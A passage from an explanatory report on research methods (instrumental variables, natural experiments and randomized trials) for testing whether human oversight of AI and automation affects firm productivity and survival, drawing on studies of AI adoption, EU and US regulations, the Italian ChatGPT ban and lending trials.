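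| The above, plus management practices, education and type of production | −0.4% |
| The above, plus age | −0.3% |
| The above, plus buildings and machinery | −1.33% |

The three middle figures, all below 1%, are too small to distinguish from zero. Adjusting for size, industry, energy use and ownership removed most of AI's apparent benefit, and also adjusting for management practices made little further difference. The last row compares factories with similar amounts of labor and capital, so it measures a loss of productivity.

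If AI changes how managers work, as McElheran and colleagues report it does at older factories, controlling for management may remove part of AI's effect. A study of oversight would face the same problem. Firms often score higher on indexes of good management if they monitor their operations closely, so controlling for such an index might remove some of the differences in oversight that the study was meant to examine.

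### An instrument for AI use

Unlike controls, an instrument can deal with traits that nobody has measured, if it shifts AI use but affects productivity in no other way. The survey asked managers what had prevented or delayed their use of AI, and about 12% named a lack of AI expertise. McElheran and colleagues used the absence of this answer as their instrument. They argue that companies are unlikely to have hired the managers for their knowledge of AI, because most had been in their jobs for over five years.

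Factories that did not report a lack of expertise scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index, and their value added was about 6% lower, or −0.064 in logarithms. If AI use caused the whole difference, its effect per standard deviation is

−0.064 ÷ 0.083 = −0.77

which is a fall of about 54% in labor productivity. After adjusting for buildings and machinery too, the estimate was −0.587, or a fall of about 44%. The margin of error is wide, running from a loss of about 13% to one of about 65%.

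The same method implied that one standard deviation more AI use reduced a factory's profit by about $11 million, as much as the average factory earned. The additional AI use also increased the stock of unfinished goods and the number of robots, and cut employment by about 43%. McElheran and colleagues attribute these effects to reorganizing production around a new technology.

### Testing the instrument's assumption

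The calculation divides by 0.083, which multiplies any direct link between the manager's answer and productivity by about 12. If factories that reported a lack of AI expertise were already 1% more productive for some other reason, the result would wrongly show AI causing a loss of roughly 11%. A difference of about 6% would account for the entire 54% loss.

Such a difference could plausibly arise even if AI has no effect. Managers may notice that they lack AI expertise only after they have looked seriously at using AI. If the managers who have done so run better factories, the factories that don't report a lack of expertise will be less productive.

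In the first of several checks, McElheran and colleagues tested whether factories that reported a lack of AI expertise were badly run. If they were, the other factories should have been more productive, but they were less productive. This counts against bias from poor management in general, but the better managers may still have been the ones who reported the problem.

They also tried a different answer to the same question, that AI was widely used at the factory, as an instrument. The estimated effect was small and positive and could have been due to chance. This suggests that using the question doesn't automatically produce estimates of large losses. However, the answer comes close to directly describing AI use, so all the usual self-selection could affect it.

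The most informative check used factories where the instrument did not affect AI use. These were workshops that make small custom orders, and factories that were their firm's only site. If expertise affects productivity only through AI, it should make no difference in these factories. The estimated differences were small, about −2% for the workshops and −1% for the single-site firms. But the margins of error were about six percentage points either way, so neither result rules out a direct difference as large as the 6% behind the main estimate.

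Danish evidence suggests another way expertise could affect productivity. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) found that firms with more graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2022 were more likely to use machine learning and similar tools in the next two years. Firms with more graduates in other subjects were more likely to use generative AI. McElheran and colleagues controlled for the share of workers with degrees but not for what those workers had studied. Engineers probably also improve production in ways unrelated to AI, which would make the loss from AI look smaller than it was.

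### Why the 44% loss describes few factories

Even if the assumption holds, the instrument provides information only about factories whose use of AI depended on having expertise. Whatever the manager answers, a large manufacturer with plenty of data may adopt AI and hire the experts it needs, and a small workshop may never adopt it.

McElheran and colleagues estimate that about 3% of factories were marginal adopters, meaning that they used an above-median amount of AI only because they had the expertise. Marginal adopters were 42% more likely than average to belong to a firm with several sites, but 60% less likely to be highly digitized and 48% less likely to be at their firm's headquarters. They may have had the skills to install AI but not enough good data to run it well. Factories that would have adopted AI anyway could have lost much less than marginal adopters, or gained.

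We therefore can't conclude that AI cut the productivity of American factories by 44%. The 1.33% figure covers a much broader group, but self-selection may still distort it, and errors in measuring AI use may have shrunk it.

A separate analysis followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017 and compared each with its own past. It assumed that almost no firm used AI in 2012. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with a fall of about 2% in value added, after adjusting for the firm's labor and capital. The estimates imply that firms younger than about 13 gained and older ones lost.

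### Later growth among the survivors

Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment, 0.5% in revenue and 0.3% in revenue per worker. McElheran and colleagues describe the pattern as a J-curve, in which firms first lose while they reorganize, then gain.

The growth figures cover only firms that were still in the data in 2021, so survivorship bias could be large relative to such small gains. If firms with one standard deviation more AI use closed one percentage point more often over the four years, counting each closure as a loss of all the firm's jobs would erase the 0.8% advantage in employment. Extra closures are a real possibility, since the same study finds heavy early losses at some factories. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that the later gains may be overstated.

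Because of the initial losses, the result of a survival study can also depend on when the study starts. One that started just after adoption could find that automation endangers firms, while one that started four years later, and so included only the firms that had survived, could find the opposite.

### Fewer human checks at older factories

The losses were concentrated at factories more than 25 years old. At these factories, AI use also reduced what economists call structured management, such as setting clear targets and reviewing performance regularly. For example, ordinary workers reviewed performance data less and were less aware of production targets.

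McElheran and colleagues calculate that the loss of these practices alone would have cut productivity at older factories by 32%, out of a total loss of 68%, and conclude that it explains roughly half of the total. But percentage losses compound, so three successive losses of 32% would leave 0.68³ = 31% of the original productivity, a total loss of about 69%. The lost practices therefore explain only about a third of the total, which is also the share given in the April 2025 version of the paper.

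This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring human oversight. It suggests that automation can displace human checks and that losing them can be expensive, which would support the hypothesis that oversight protects firms. But the workers reviewed production in general, not necessarily AI decisions. The estimate also depends on the same instrument as the 44% loss, and on other researchers' measurement of how management affected productivity in Indian factories.

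AI also affected factories that didn't use it. The instrumental-variable estimate was that labor productivity was about 40% higher at factories whose sister sites in the same firm used AI. If so, comparing AI users with their sister factories understates AI's benefit because the sister factories gain too, which is the opposite of the bias from comparing them with competitors.

### What an instrument for oversight would need

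An instrument for AI use can't isolate the effect of oversight, because it may change both AI use and oversight. Employees who understand AI can help a factory install it and can also notice its mistakes. The 44% loss could therefore combine the effects of more AI and of better or worse oversight.

To separate the two, a researcher needs at least two instruments that move automation and oversight in different proportions. Suppose AI expertise raises a lender's automation by 0.3 standard deviations and its oversight by 0.1, and lowers the log hazard of closing by 0.01. A change in its software's default settings leaves automation alone but raises oversight by 0.2, and raises the log hazard by 0.04. If β₁ is the effect of automation and β₂ the effect of oversight, then

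0.3 × β₁ + 0.1 × β₂ = −0.01

0.2 × β₂ = +0.04

The solution is β₁ = −0.10 and β₂ = +0.20, so automation makes the lender more likely to survive and oversight makes it less likely to. A researcher who used expertise alone and ignored oversight would estimate the effect of automation at −0.01 ÷ 0.3 = −0.033, a third of its real size, and would learn nothing about the effect of oversight.

Real instruments for oversight are hard to find. When a large insurer closes its local office, experienced claims reviewers become cheaper for other firms in the area to hire. But those firms may also pick up the insurer's customers, which would help them survive whether or not they hired any reviewers. If a regulator assigns inspectors in rotation, some may demand more review than others, but those inspectors may also impose larger fines.

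Default settings are more promising. Suppose a software supplier begins to require human approval of automated refusals, and introduces the change when each lender's contract is renewed. Renewal dates probably have little to do with a lender's financial health. The supplier would have to keep the AI model the same for every lender, because a better model introduced at the same time would also affect survival. And if every lender had the new setting within a year, the difference between them might not last long enough to affect closures.

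The researcher would also have to check that the new setting changed effective oversight. They could plant errors at some of the lenders to see whether reviewers caught more mistakes or just clicked "approve" more often. They could also look at customers that use the software only to store documents and so have no automated refusals to review. If those customers' closure rate changed as well, the setting was probably affecting firms in some other way.

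The instrument must also be strong. In the earlier example with perfect measurement, a study needed 196 closures to detect the effect of oversight. If the instrument accounts for only 4% of the variation in oversight, the study needs about 196 ÷ 0.04 = 4,900 closures, or roughly 20,000 firms followed for five years at a closure rate of 5%. The instrument that McElheran and colleagues used accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation in AI use. An equally weak instrument for oversight would need about 250,000 closures, which is why a law that forces many firms to add reviewers at once appeals to researchers.

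## Laws and bans as natural experiments

A law that requires human review can change oversight at hundreds of firms on the same day, whether or not they are well managed. Researchers call this a natural experiment because the legislature assigns reviewers to some firms and not others, roughly as an experimenter would. However, lawmakers rarely choose the affected firms at random, and firms often find a way around the rule.

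### Parallel trends

The usual method is difference-in-differences, the comparison of changes that economists also applied to robots. Suppose 4% of lenders close each year in each of two neighboring states. One state then requires a person to review every automated refusal. The following year, 6% of its lenders close, compared with 5% in the other state. The estimated effect of the law is

(6% − 4%) − (5% − 4%) = +1 percentage point

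The increase in the other state stands in for what would have happened without the law, perhaps because interest rates rose.

The estimate is right only if both closure rates would have risen equally without the law, an assumption called parallel trends. Comparing the rates in earlier years can miss a violation of this assumption, because legislatures often act after a scandal. If a state requires review because several of its lenders have just made thousands of bad loans, closures there would probably have risen anyway, and a researcher might wrongly attribute the increase to the review requirement.

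The parallel-trends assumption also depends on the units. Suppose 2% of lenders close each year in the state with the law and 6% in the other state, and a recession doubles both rates. In percentage points, the estimate is (4 − 2) − (12 − 6) = −4, so the law appears to prevent closures. On the logarithmic scale of a hazard model, the estimate is zero because both rates doubled. When two states start with different closure rates, their trends can't be parallel on both scales unless neither rate changes, so a researcher should choose the scale before seeing the results.

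### The mandate test

Comparing closures between states shows how much compulsory review harms an industry. The claim that competition removes human oversight is about rivals in the same market, so a law that applies to all of them can test it more directly. If strict firms were losing customers because lax firms saved money on review, those losses should stop once the law ends that saving.

Suppose that in every state, firms with little human oversight gain 2 percentage points of market share a year from firms with more. One state then makes all firms carry out effective human review.

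| | Lax firms' yearly gain before | Lax firms' yearly gain after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law | 2 points | 0 points | −2 |
| Other states | 2 points | 2 points | 0 |

The effect of the law is −2 − 0 = −2 points a year. The law removed the lax firms' whole advantage, which suggests that the advantage came from their lack of oversight. Every figure in the table compares lax firms with strict ones, so a recession that hurts both equally doesn't change the result. The researcher must classify firms by the oversight they had before anyone expected the law, because afterwards they will all claim to be strict.

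Other results would support other hypotheses. If lax firms were growing because they automated more, not because they reviewed less, they would keep gaining 2 points a year after the law, and the effect would be zero. If oversight protects firms, lax firms might have been losing a point a year before the law. Forcing them to review would stop the loss, so the effect would be +1.

It also matters when the effect is measured, because lax firms have to hire and train reviewers while strict firms already have them. That one-time cost could stop lax firms from growing for a year or two even if review costs little afterwards. If their yearly gain fell to zero and then returned to 2 points, one explanation would be hiring costs, and another would be that the new reviewers had stopped paying attention. A test with planted errors could reveal whether they had.

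An effect of zero could also mean that the law never changed effective oversight. Suppose strict firms correct 50% of their machines' errors and lax firms correct 10%. If the law raises the lax firms' rate only to 20%, it closes a quarter of the gap. If their yearly gain then falls by half a point, closing the whole gap would lower it by 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2 points, provided that the effect is proportional to the share of the gap closed.

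Firms' growth varies so much that the test needs a large industry. If lax and strict firms each start with half the market and lax firms gain 2 percentage points of market share a year, lax firms' sales grow by about 4% and strict firms' sales shrink by about 4%, a difference of 8 points. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of 30 points, a study with one year of data before the law and one after would need about 880 firms in each of four groups (lax and strict, with and without the law) for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Five years of data before the law and five after would reduce that to about 180 firms per group, if a firm's growth in one year is independent of its growth in other years.

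Even a large sample is less informative when only one state has the law, because a fraud case that hurts lax lenders in that state would look like an effect of the law. Such a coincidence is less likely to mislead researchers if several states adopt the law in different years.

### Europe's rule on fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of an online loan application. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the firm must still let the person contest the decision and obtain human intervention.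 A lender that relies on either exception can therefore automate every refusal, as long as somebody is available to handle objections.

The GDPR would make a weak mandate test. It applied throughout the European Union at once, so the comparison firms have to come from outside the EU or from industries that make few automated decisions about individuals. It also changed the rules on consent, data security and fines, any of which could have shifted market shares. The directive it replaced contained a similar right, so firms already faced a version of the rule.

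Because of the word "solely", firms can also try to escape the rule by adding a person to each decision, as described earlier. European regulators have said that token human involvement doesn't exempt a decision.

A nominal reviewer could even reduce effective oversight. Suppose a lender's software wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants. A tenth of them ask for a human, and the staff who handle objections correct 70 of those 100 refusals. The lender then has an employee spend a few seconds approving each refusal, argues that its decisions are no longer fully automated, and closes the objections desk. If the employee notices 1% of the errors, the lender corrects only 10. The share of refusals involving a person rises from 10% or less to 100%, while the share of errors corrected falls from 7% to 1%.

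### The SCHUFA ruling

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed this way out of Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that companies could otherwise avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another apply it.

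The ruling could serve as a natural experiment if it forced some lenders to do more human review. A researcher might compare German lenders that almost always followed the score with lenders whose staff often departed from it. But the Court's adviser, the Advocate General, had published an opinion with much of the same reasoning in March 2023, nearly nine months before the judgment, and lenders that read it could have changed their procedures early. A study that used November 2023 as its baseline would then miss part of the effect, so it should measure baseline oversight in 2022 or earlier.

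It is also unclear how much review the ruling required. It placed duties on the company that produced the score and left a German court to decide whether national law already authorized the scoring, so banks did not necessarily have to hire reviewers.

Whether the ruling applies also depends on how lenders behave. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, notes that the Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court set no numerical threshold, so a lender might try to escape the ruling by approving some low-scoring applicants. If it approved one in ten of them at random, its override rate would rise to 10%, but its staff would be no better at recognizing the software's errors.

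### The AI Act's delayed requirements

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring effective oversight. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Under *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), organizations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". An employee who has five seconds to approve each refusal and no power to reverse it would be unlikely to meet that requirement.

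Neither requirement applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both to December 2, 2027 for some uses of AI. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education and credit assessment among them. For AI in products already covered by European safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. A study that followed firms for five years from December 2027 couldn't be completed until the end of 2032.

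The delay took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline for the first group. Careful firms had probably hired reviewers by then. If researchers measured oversight only in late 2027, they would assume those firms had always been strict and underestimate the law's effect. Records from before the Act became law in 2024 would be a better baseline, though few firms measured their oversight that early.

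AI systems already in use before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A lender that wants to avoid the oversight rules therefore has a reason to install new software in November 2027 and change it as little as possible. Comparing exempt systems with covered ones would mix the effect of the law with self-selection, because the firms most eager to avoid review would be among the exempt. Exempt firms might also use older software that makes more errors, which could cancel out their savings on reviewers.

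Insurance offers a more promising comparison because the Act's high-risk list includes AI that sets prices for life and health insurance but not for car insurance. Researchers could compare market shares in the two kinds of insurance before and after the rules take effect, using the mandate test in place of the comparison between states. This would work only if the two markets had similar trends beforehand, and the comparison would be weaker if insurers that sell both kinds applied the same procedures to each.

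The Act also introduces requirements for risk management, data quality and record-keeping on the same dates, so a lax insurer that lost market share might have been struggling with the paperwork rather than human oversight. Comparing insurers that already had good records but few reviewers with those that had many reviewers but poor records could help separate the costs.

### California's rule for health insurers

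The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying health care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide what is medically necessary, and they must consider the patient's circumstances and, where applicable, clinical history. The law took effect on January 1, 2025, according to the law firm Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*.

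An insurer can't avoid this law by adding a nominal human, because the law requires a licensed clinician to make the decision. But the law may have changed the written rules little. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, existing law already gave such decisions to licensed professionals. The duty to consider each patient's circumstances matters more, because a doctor who signs denials in batches without opening the files, as former Cigna employees described, would not meet it. The law's effect therefore depends mainly on enforcement.

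The regulator has unusually good access for testing oversight. It must check compliance during its regular inspections of health plans, and the plans' software must be open to inspection, so it could ask for review times or plant errors. A plan that denies care must also give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. With enough denial letters, researchers could estimate how many cases each reviewer handles, much as they can for one Cigna doctor from ProPublica's figures.

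Insurers could also respond by denying fewer requests. Suppose software flags 10,000 requests for denial, each for treatment that costs $50, and a proper review costs $60. Paying for all the treatment would cost $500,000, while reviewing the requests would cost $600,000 even if the reviewers upheld every denial. An insurer that paid would have higher costs without adding any reviewers, and researchers who ignored its payments might conclude that human review was expensive.

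Finding a comparison group is difficult. The rule applies to plans in Medi-Cal, California's public insurance program for people with low incomes, only if the state obtains any necessary federal approvals and doesn't put federal funding at risk. But these plans differ from commercial plans in their customers and sources of revenue. Employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves are generally exempt from state insurance laws, but many hire an insurer to process the claims. If the insurer used the same reviewers for those claims as for its own plans, oversight would rise in the comparison group too. The law also sets rules on discrimination and the use of patient data, so it changed more than review.

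### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 prohibits employers in New York City from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for racial and gender bias, and it requires employers to publish the results and notify applicants. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says the law took effect on January 1, 2023, and that enforcement began on July 5. The law doesn't require human review, but it shows how firms behave when a rule depends on how much influence people have over a decision.

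The law covers a tool if the employer relies only on its score, uses the score to overrule other conclusions, or gives it more weight than any other factor. Suppose two employers use the same software. One bases 45% of each decision on the score, 35% on an interview and 20% on references. The other gives the score and the interview 40% each. The law covers the first employer but not the second. Employers set and report these weights themselves.

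For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers in October and November 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's websites for evidence of compliance. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 with openings in the city, 14 had published an audit.

The 95% of employers without an audit didn't necessarily break the law. They might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law didn't apply, or might have sent their notices by e-mail. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is violating the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

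A natural experiment is of little use if researchers can't tell which firms it affected. Suppose a law changed the practices of 5% of employers and slowed their growth by 10 percentage points. Average growth across all employers would fall by only half a point. Detecting that would take about 400 times as many firms as detecting the 10-point effect, because the effect is 20 times smaller and the necessary sample grows with the square of that ratio.

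The employers that publish audits are not typical either. The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, which divide each group's selection or scoring rate by the highest group's rate. Only nine were below 0.8, a common warning sign of discrimination. But people in the auditing industry said in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. More audits have appeared since, and Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 116 by early November 2024, in 44 reports.

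Weak enforcement may explain some of this behavior. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. According to AI Audits USA, a website about these audits, the city had found one problem across 32 companies where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations. A researcher who used the city's findings to identify the affected firms would have missed nearly all of them.

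One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. This is a form of relocation, in which a rule moves automation elsewhere. In data for the city alone, the employer would seem to have returned to human judgment, although the whole company had changed much less.

Firms can also relocate. If a state requires human review and a lax lender moves its head office across the border but keeps its customers, the state's business register may record an exit. The remaining lenders would be stricter on average, and the law might seem to have driven the lax lender out of business. Researchers could avoid this error by measuring market share based on where customers live and following firms across borders.

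### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

A sudden ban gives firms less time to prepare than a law. On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority found that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was collecting and processing personal data illegally. The chatbot was then inaccessible in Italy from March 31 to April 28 (*Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, 2024). The ban removed a form of automation without imposing oversight, so it can test only whether firms without AI fall behind.

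Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries, using records from GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They estimated the difference between the groups for each day around the ban. Among users affiliated with an organization, the chance of publishing a new software release fell by about 50% in the first two business days, then recovered quickly. The ban had no systematic effect on these users' total activity, or on users without an affiliation.

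The 50% drop is better evidence of a brief disruption than of lost output, because a release delayed from Monday to Wednesday would contribute to it even if the programmer eventually produced just as much.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a follow-up paper, notes that programmers immediately had several ways to get around the ban and could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology. The Italian group therefore lost only part of its access to AI, and the estimates understate the effect of losing all of it.

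*Beyond Code* (2025) compares Italian GitHub users with users in France and Portugal before, during and after the Italian ban. If the ban reduced output, output should rise again once access returns, whereas an unrelated decline in Italy would probably continue. *Beyond Code* also warns that users in the three countries may differ in ways that bias the results, even though their overall patterns of activity are similar.

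*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found that during the ban, financial analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same Italian company. Bad news about the company would affect both groups, so this comparison is more convincing than one between Italian and foreign companies. The peer-reviewed version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, also found, using software that detects AI-written text, that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. A study of an oversight law would likewise need to show that the law changed how much human review took place.

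Bertomeu and colleagues also found wider bid-ask spreads, the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell a share. Spreads tend to widen when investors have less information. They widened more for companies with few analysts or few institutional investors.

According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the paper found that the share prices of Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban. This may be weak evidence about survival, even though share prices reflect expected profits over many years. If a company is worth 16 times its yearly profit, losing a whole month's profit would lower its value by only 1 ÷ (12 × 16) = 0.5%, which is too little to explain the gap. Investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter regulation, or the exposed companies may have underperformed for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

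### The closure of the New York Stock Exchange floor

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) provides the opposite case, in which people left and electronic trading continued. Computers handle most trading there, but some brokers still work on a trading floor. On March 18, 2020, after several people tested positive for COVID-19, the exchange's owner announced that it would close the floor, and trading became fully electronic on March 23. The floor reopened on May 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020).

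Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared stocks affected by the closure with a control group. Bid-ask spreads and pricing errors rose for the affected stocks relative to the control group. The University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* puts the rise in pricing errors at 2% to 6%.

The parallel trends assumption is a serious concern because the floor closed during one of the most turbulent months in stock market history, and the pandemic could have affected NYSE stocks differently from the control group even if the floor had stayed open. The two partial reopenings help, because a difference caused only by the pandemic would be unlikely to shrink on those particular dates. Brogaard and colleagues used the reopenings mainly to find out why the floor mattered, and concluded that meeting in person helps traders pass on information.

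Despite the worse prices, the closure had not significantly reduced the NYSE's market share by May 2020, according to a news report in the Lincoln Daily News, *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* No other American exchange had a floor for trading stocks, so if many customers had chosen the NYSE for its floor traders, its share should have fallen when the floor closed.

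The stable market share is weak evidence that human involvement can improve a service without attracting customers. But customers who valued the trading floor couldn't find one elsewhere, and they may have expected it to reopen soon. Floor traders also mainly traded for clients and exchanged information, so the study measures the value of people working alongside machines and provides little evidence about the value of people checking them.

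### Why short shocks can't measure survival

The ChatGPT ban lasted four weeks and the floor closure lasted nine. If 5% of firms close each year, only about 0.4% close in four weeks. A study in which half the firms lost access to AI for four weeks would need about 11,000 firms to detect a doubling of those firms' risk of closing, and about 860,000 to detect a 10% increase.

The main problem is that firms can survive a bad month, and a larger sample would not solve it. A company with enough cash for three months can pay its staff while its programmers wait for ChatGPT to return, even if five years without AI would ruin it. Most of the firms that closed in April 2023 must have been in trouble long before.

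Firms also respond differently to a temporary change than to a permanent one. Few firms would redesign a review department for four weeks, and customers have little time to notice that a rival has become cheaper. The first days of a ban may exaggerate its lasting effect, because workers haven't yet found substitutes. Or they may understate it if firms have only begun to organize their work around AI, as was probably true in early 2023.

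Short shocks can still help test the first part of the claim, that oversight takes money or time. If a fault at a software supplier disabled human approval at some lenders for a week, researchers could measure how many more applications those lenders processed and how many more errors they made. They would need a change that lasts for years to find out whether the difference affects survival.

Repealing a staffing requirement can create a natural experiment. Oregon prohibited drivers from pumping their own gasoline for more than 70 years. It relaxed the rule in rural counties first and allowed self-service throughout the state in 2023. Neighboring Washington already allowed it, so Oregon stations near the border had competitors with lower labor costs. If paying attendants put those stations at a disadvantage, they should have closed more often than stations farther from the border, and the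 gap should have narrowed after 2023. Researchers would have to account for the two states' different fuel taxes. The case is also an imperfect guide to human oversight, because customers can pump their own gasoline but may never see the errors a reviewer corrects.

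## Randomized trials and simulated markets

If firms agree, researchers can run a randomized trial, the standard way to test new drugs, instead of waiting for a law to change oversight. A lottery decides how closely each firm reviews its machines. Because the assignment doesn't depend on how well a firm is managed, how fast its sales are growing or how close it is to failing, these differences can't systematically favor one group.

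In the earlier example of good managers who tended to review strictly, 4.5% of strict lenders and 6.5% of lax ones closed each year, although review had no effect on closures. If a lottery had chosen the strict lenders, about half of each group would have been well managed, and about 5.5% of each would have closed. Small groups can still differ by chance. The shares of well-managed lenders would often differ by ten percentage points with 50 lenders per group, while a difference of two points would be more typical with 1,000.

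In the most direct trial, researchers would make several hundred randomly chosen firms give up human review for ten years and count how many closed. Nobody could run it, because few owners would risk ruining their company, the customers harmed by uncorrected errors would not have agreed to take part, and some laws require a person to decide. A lender without reviewers would also probably hire some after its first expensive mistake, and the AI would change many times before the trial ended.

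### A trial that companies might accept

A bank could more easily run a one-year trial across its branches. It would randomly assign each branch to review every automated decision, review only the cases that look risky, or do no more review than the law requires. The table applies the invented lender's costs and error rates to a branch with 2,000 applications a year, of which the software decides 40 wrongly. For simplicity, it assumes the law requires no review.

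| | Full review | Risk-based review | Legal minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed | 2,000 | 300 | 0 |
| Yearly cost | $8,000 | $3,600 | $0 |
| Errors corrected | 24 | 15 | 0 |

Risk-based review pays for itself if an uncorrected error costs the bank more than about $240. Full review costs $4,400 more and corrects nine more errors, so it is the best choice only if an error costs almost $500 or more. A trial that compared only full review with no review would give a break-even point of $333 and leave out the cheaper option.

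The bank would record costs, decision times, profits and serious errors. It couldn't rely on branches to report their own errors, because a branch that reviews every decision finds mistakes that other branches miss. Outside examiners should recheck a random sample of decisions from every branch without knowing which group the branch is in. The bank could also plant errors to test whether the full-review branches were actually checking decisions.

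A company's branches share its money, so they can't go bankrupt separately. A trial that measures whether firms close therefore needs independent firms, such as small lenders that all use the same software. The software supplier could recruit volunteer firms, randomly assign each a human review setting for two or three years, and let researchers follow them in business registers long after the trial ends.

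If the lenders compete, the researchers could randomize whole towns as well. In some towns every lender in the trial would review strictly, and in others only half would. If strict lenders lost customers only in the mixed towns, they would probably be losing them to lax rivals.

### Randomizing the offer

In an encouragement design, a lottery decides which firms are offered help or a subsidy, and each firm still chooses its own practice. The offer is therefore an instrument that is truly randomly assigned. Suppose researchers offer free reviewer training to a random half of 1,000 lenders. In that half, 50% use strict review, compared with 20% of the other lenders, and average profit is 0.6% lower. If the offer affected profit only by changing review, strict review lowered profit by 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2% at the lenders that adopted it because of the offer.

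More firms would agree to such a trial, but it would also need more firms. If the offer changes the practice of only 30% of them, the trial needs about 1 ÷ 0.3² = 11 times as many firms as one in which every firm complies. Subsidizing reviewers' wages would remove the cost that is supposed to put strict firms at a disadvantage. The researchers would have to subtract the subsidy from profits, and even then it might have kept some firms open.

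*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) used a design of this kind with 515 fast-growing startups. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all the firms received access to AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training during a ten-week program. A randomly chosen group also saw case studies of companies that had reorganized their work around AI, while the others attended general workshops on entrepreneurship.

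The firms that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. Average revenue would also be 1.9 times as high if ten out of 100 startups earned ten times as much and the other 90 gained nothing, so the average is weak evidence about whether a typical firm became less likely to close. The case studies may also have improved the startups' business plans in ways unrelated to AI.

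The trial shows that researchers can randomize an intervention that changes how whole firms use AI. In a similar trial, researchers could show startups how other companies check their AI's work.

### Trials with entrepreneurs and lenders

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes a five-month trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, some of whom were randomly chosen to receive a business adviser built on GPT-4. The published version reports no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. But the adviser caused entrepreneurs who had been doing badly before the trial to do almost 10% worse, and it may have helped those who had been doing well to do over 15% better.

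The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. This is some evidence that the value of human judgment over an AI depends on who exercises it. However, the trial can't measure the effect of oversight, because every entrepreneur was free to ignore the adviser and there was no group in which the AI made the decisions.

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) came closer by randomizing who could change the machine's output. The study covered 428 suppliers that lend to business customers by letting them pay later. A credit-scoring company recommended a credit limit for each customer, and many suppliers needed its report to approve a loan. A random half of the suppliers received a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit. None of them knew they were in an experiment.

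Over the next two months, defaults fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among the others. Defaults included any bill up to 30 days late, so the result mostly concerns slow payment rather than large losses. The improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the machine had little information. Where many suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider had worse payment records than the others, perhaps because they accepted more risk to win sales.

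Their orders also grew 68% more, according to Costello and colleagues. That figure is hard to reconcile with their finding that the slider didn't increase total lending, and some of the orders were only projections. The suppliers without the slider weren't fully automated, since actual lending before the trial differed from the recommendation by 62% on average. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding human discretion to a process that already had some. Costello also sat on the scoring company's advisory board.

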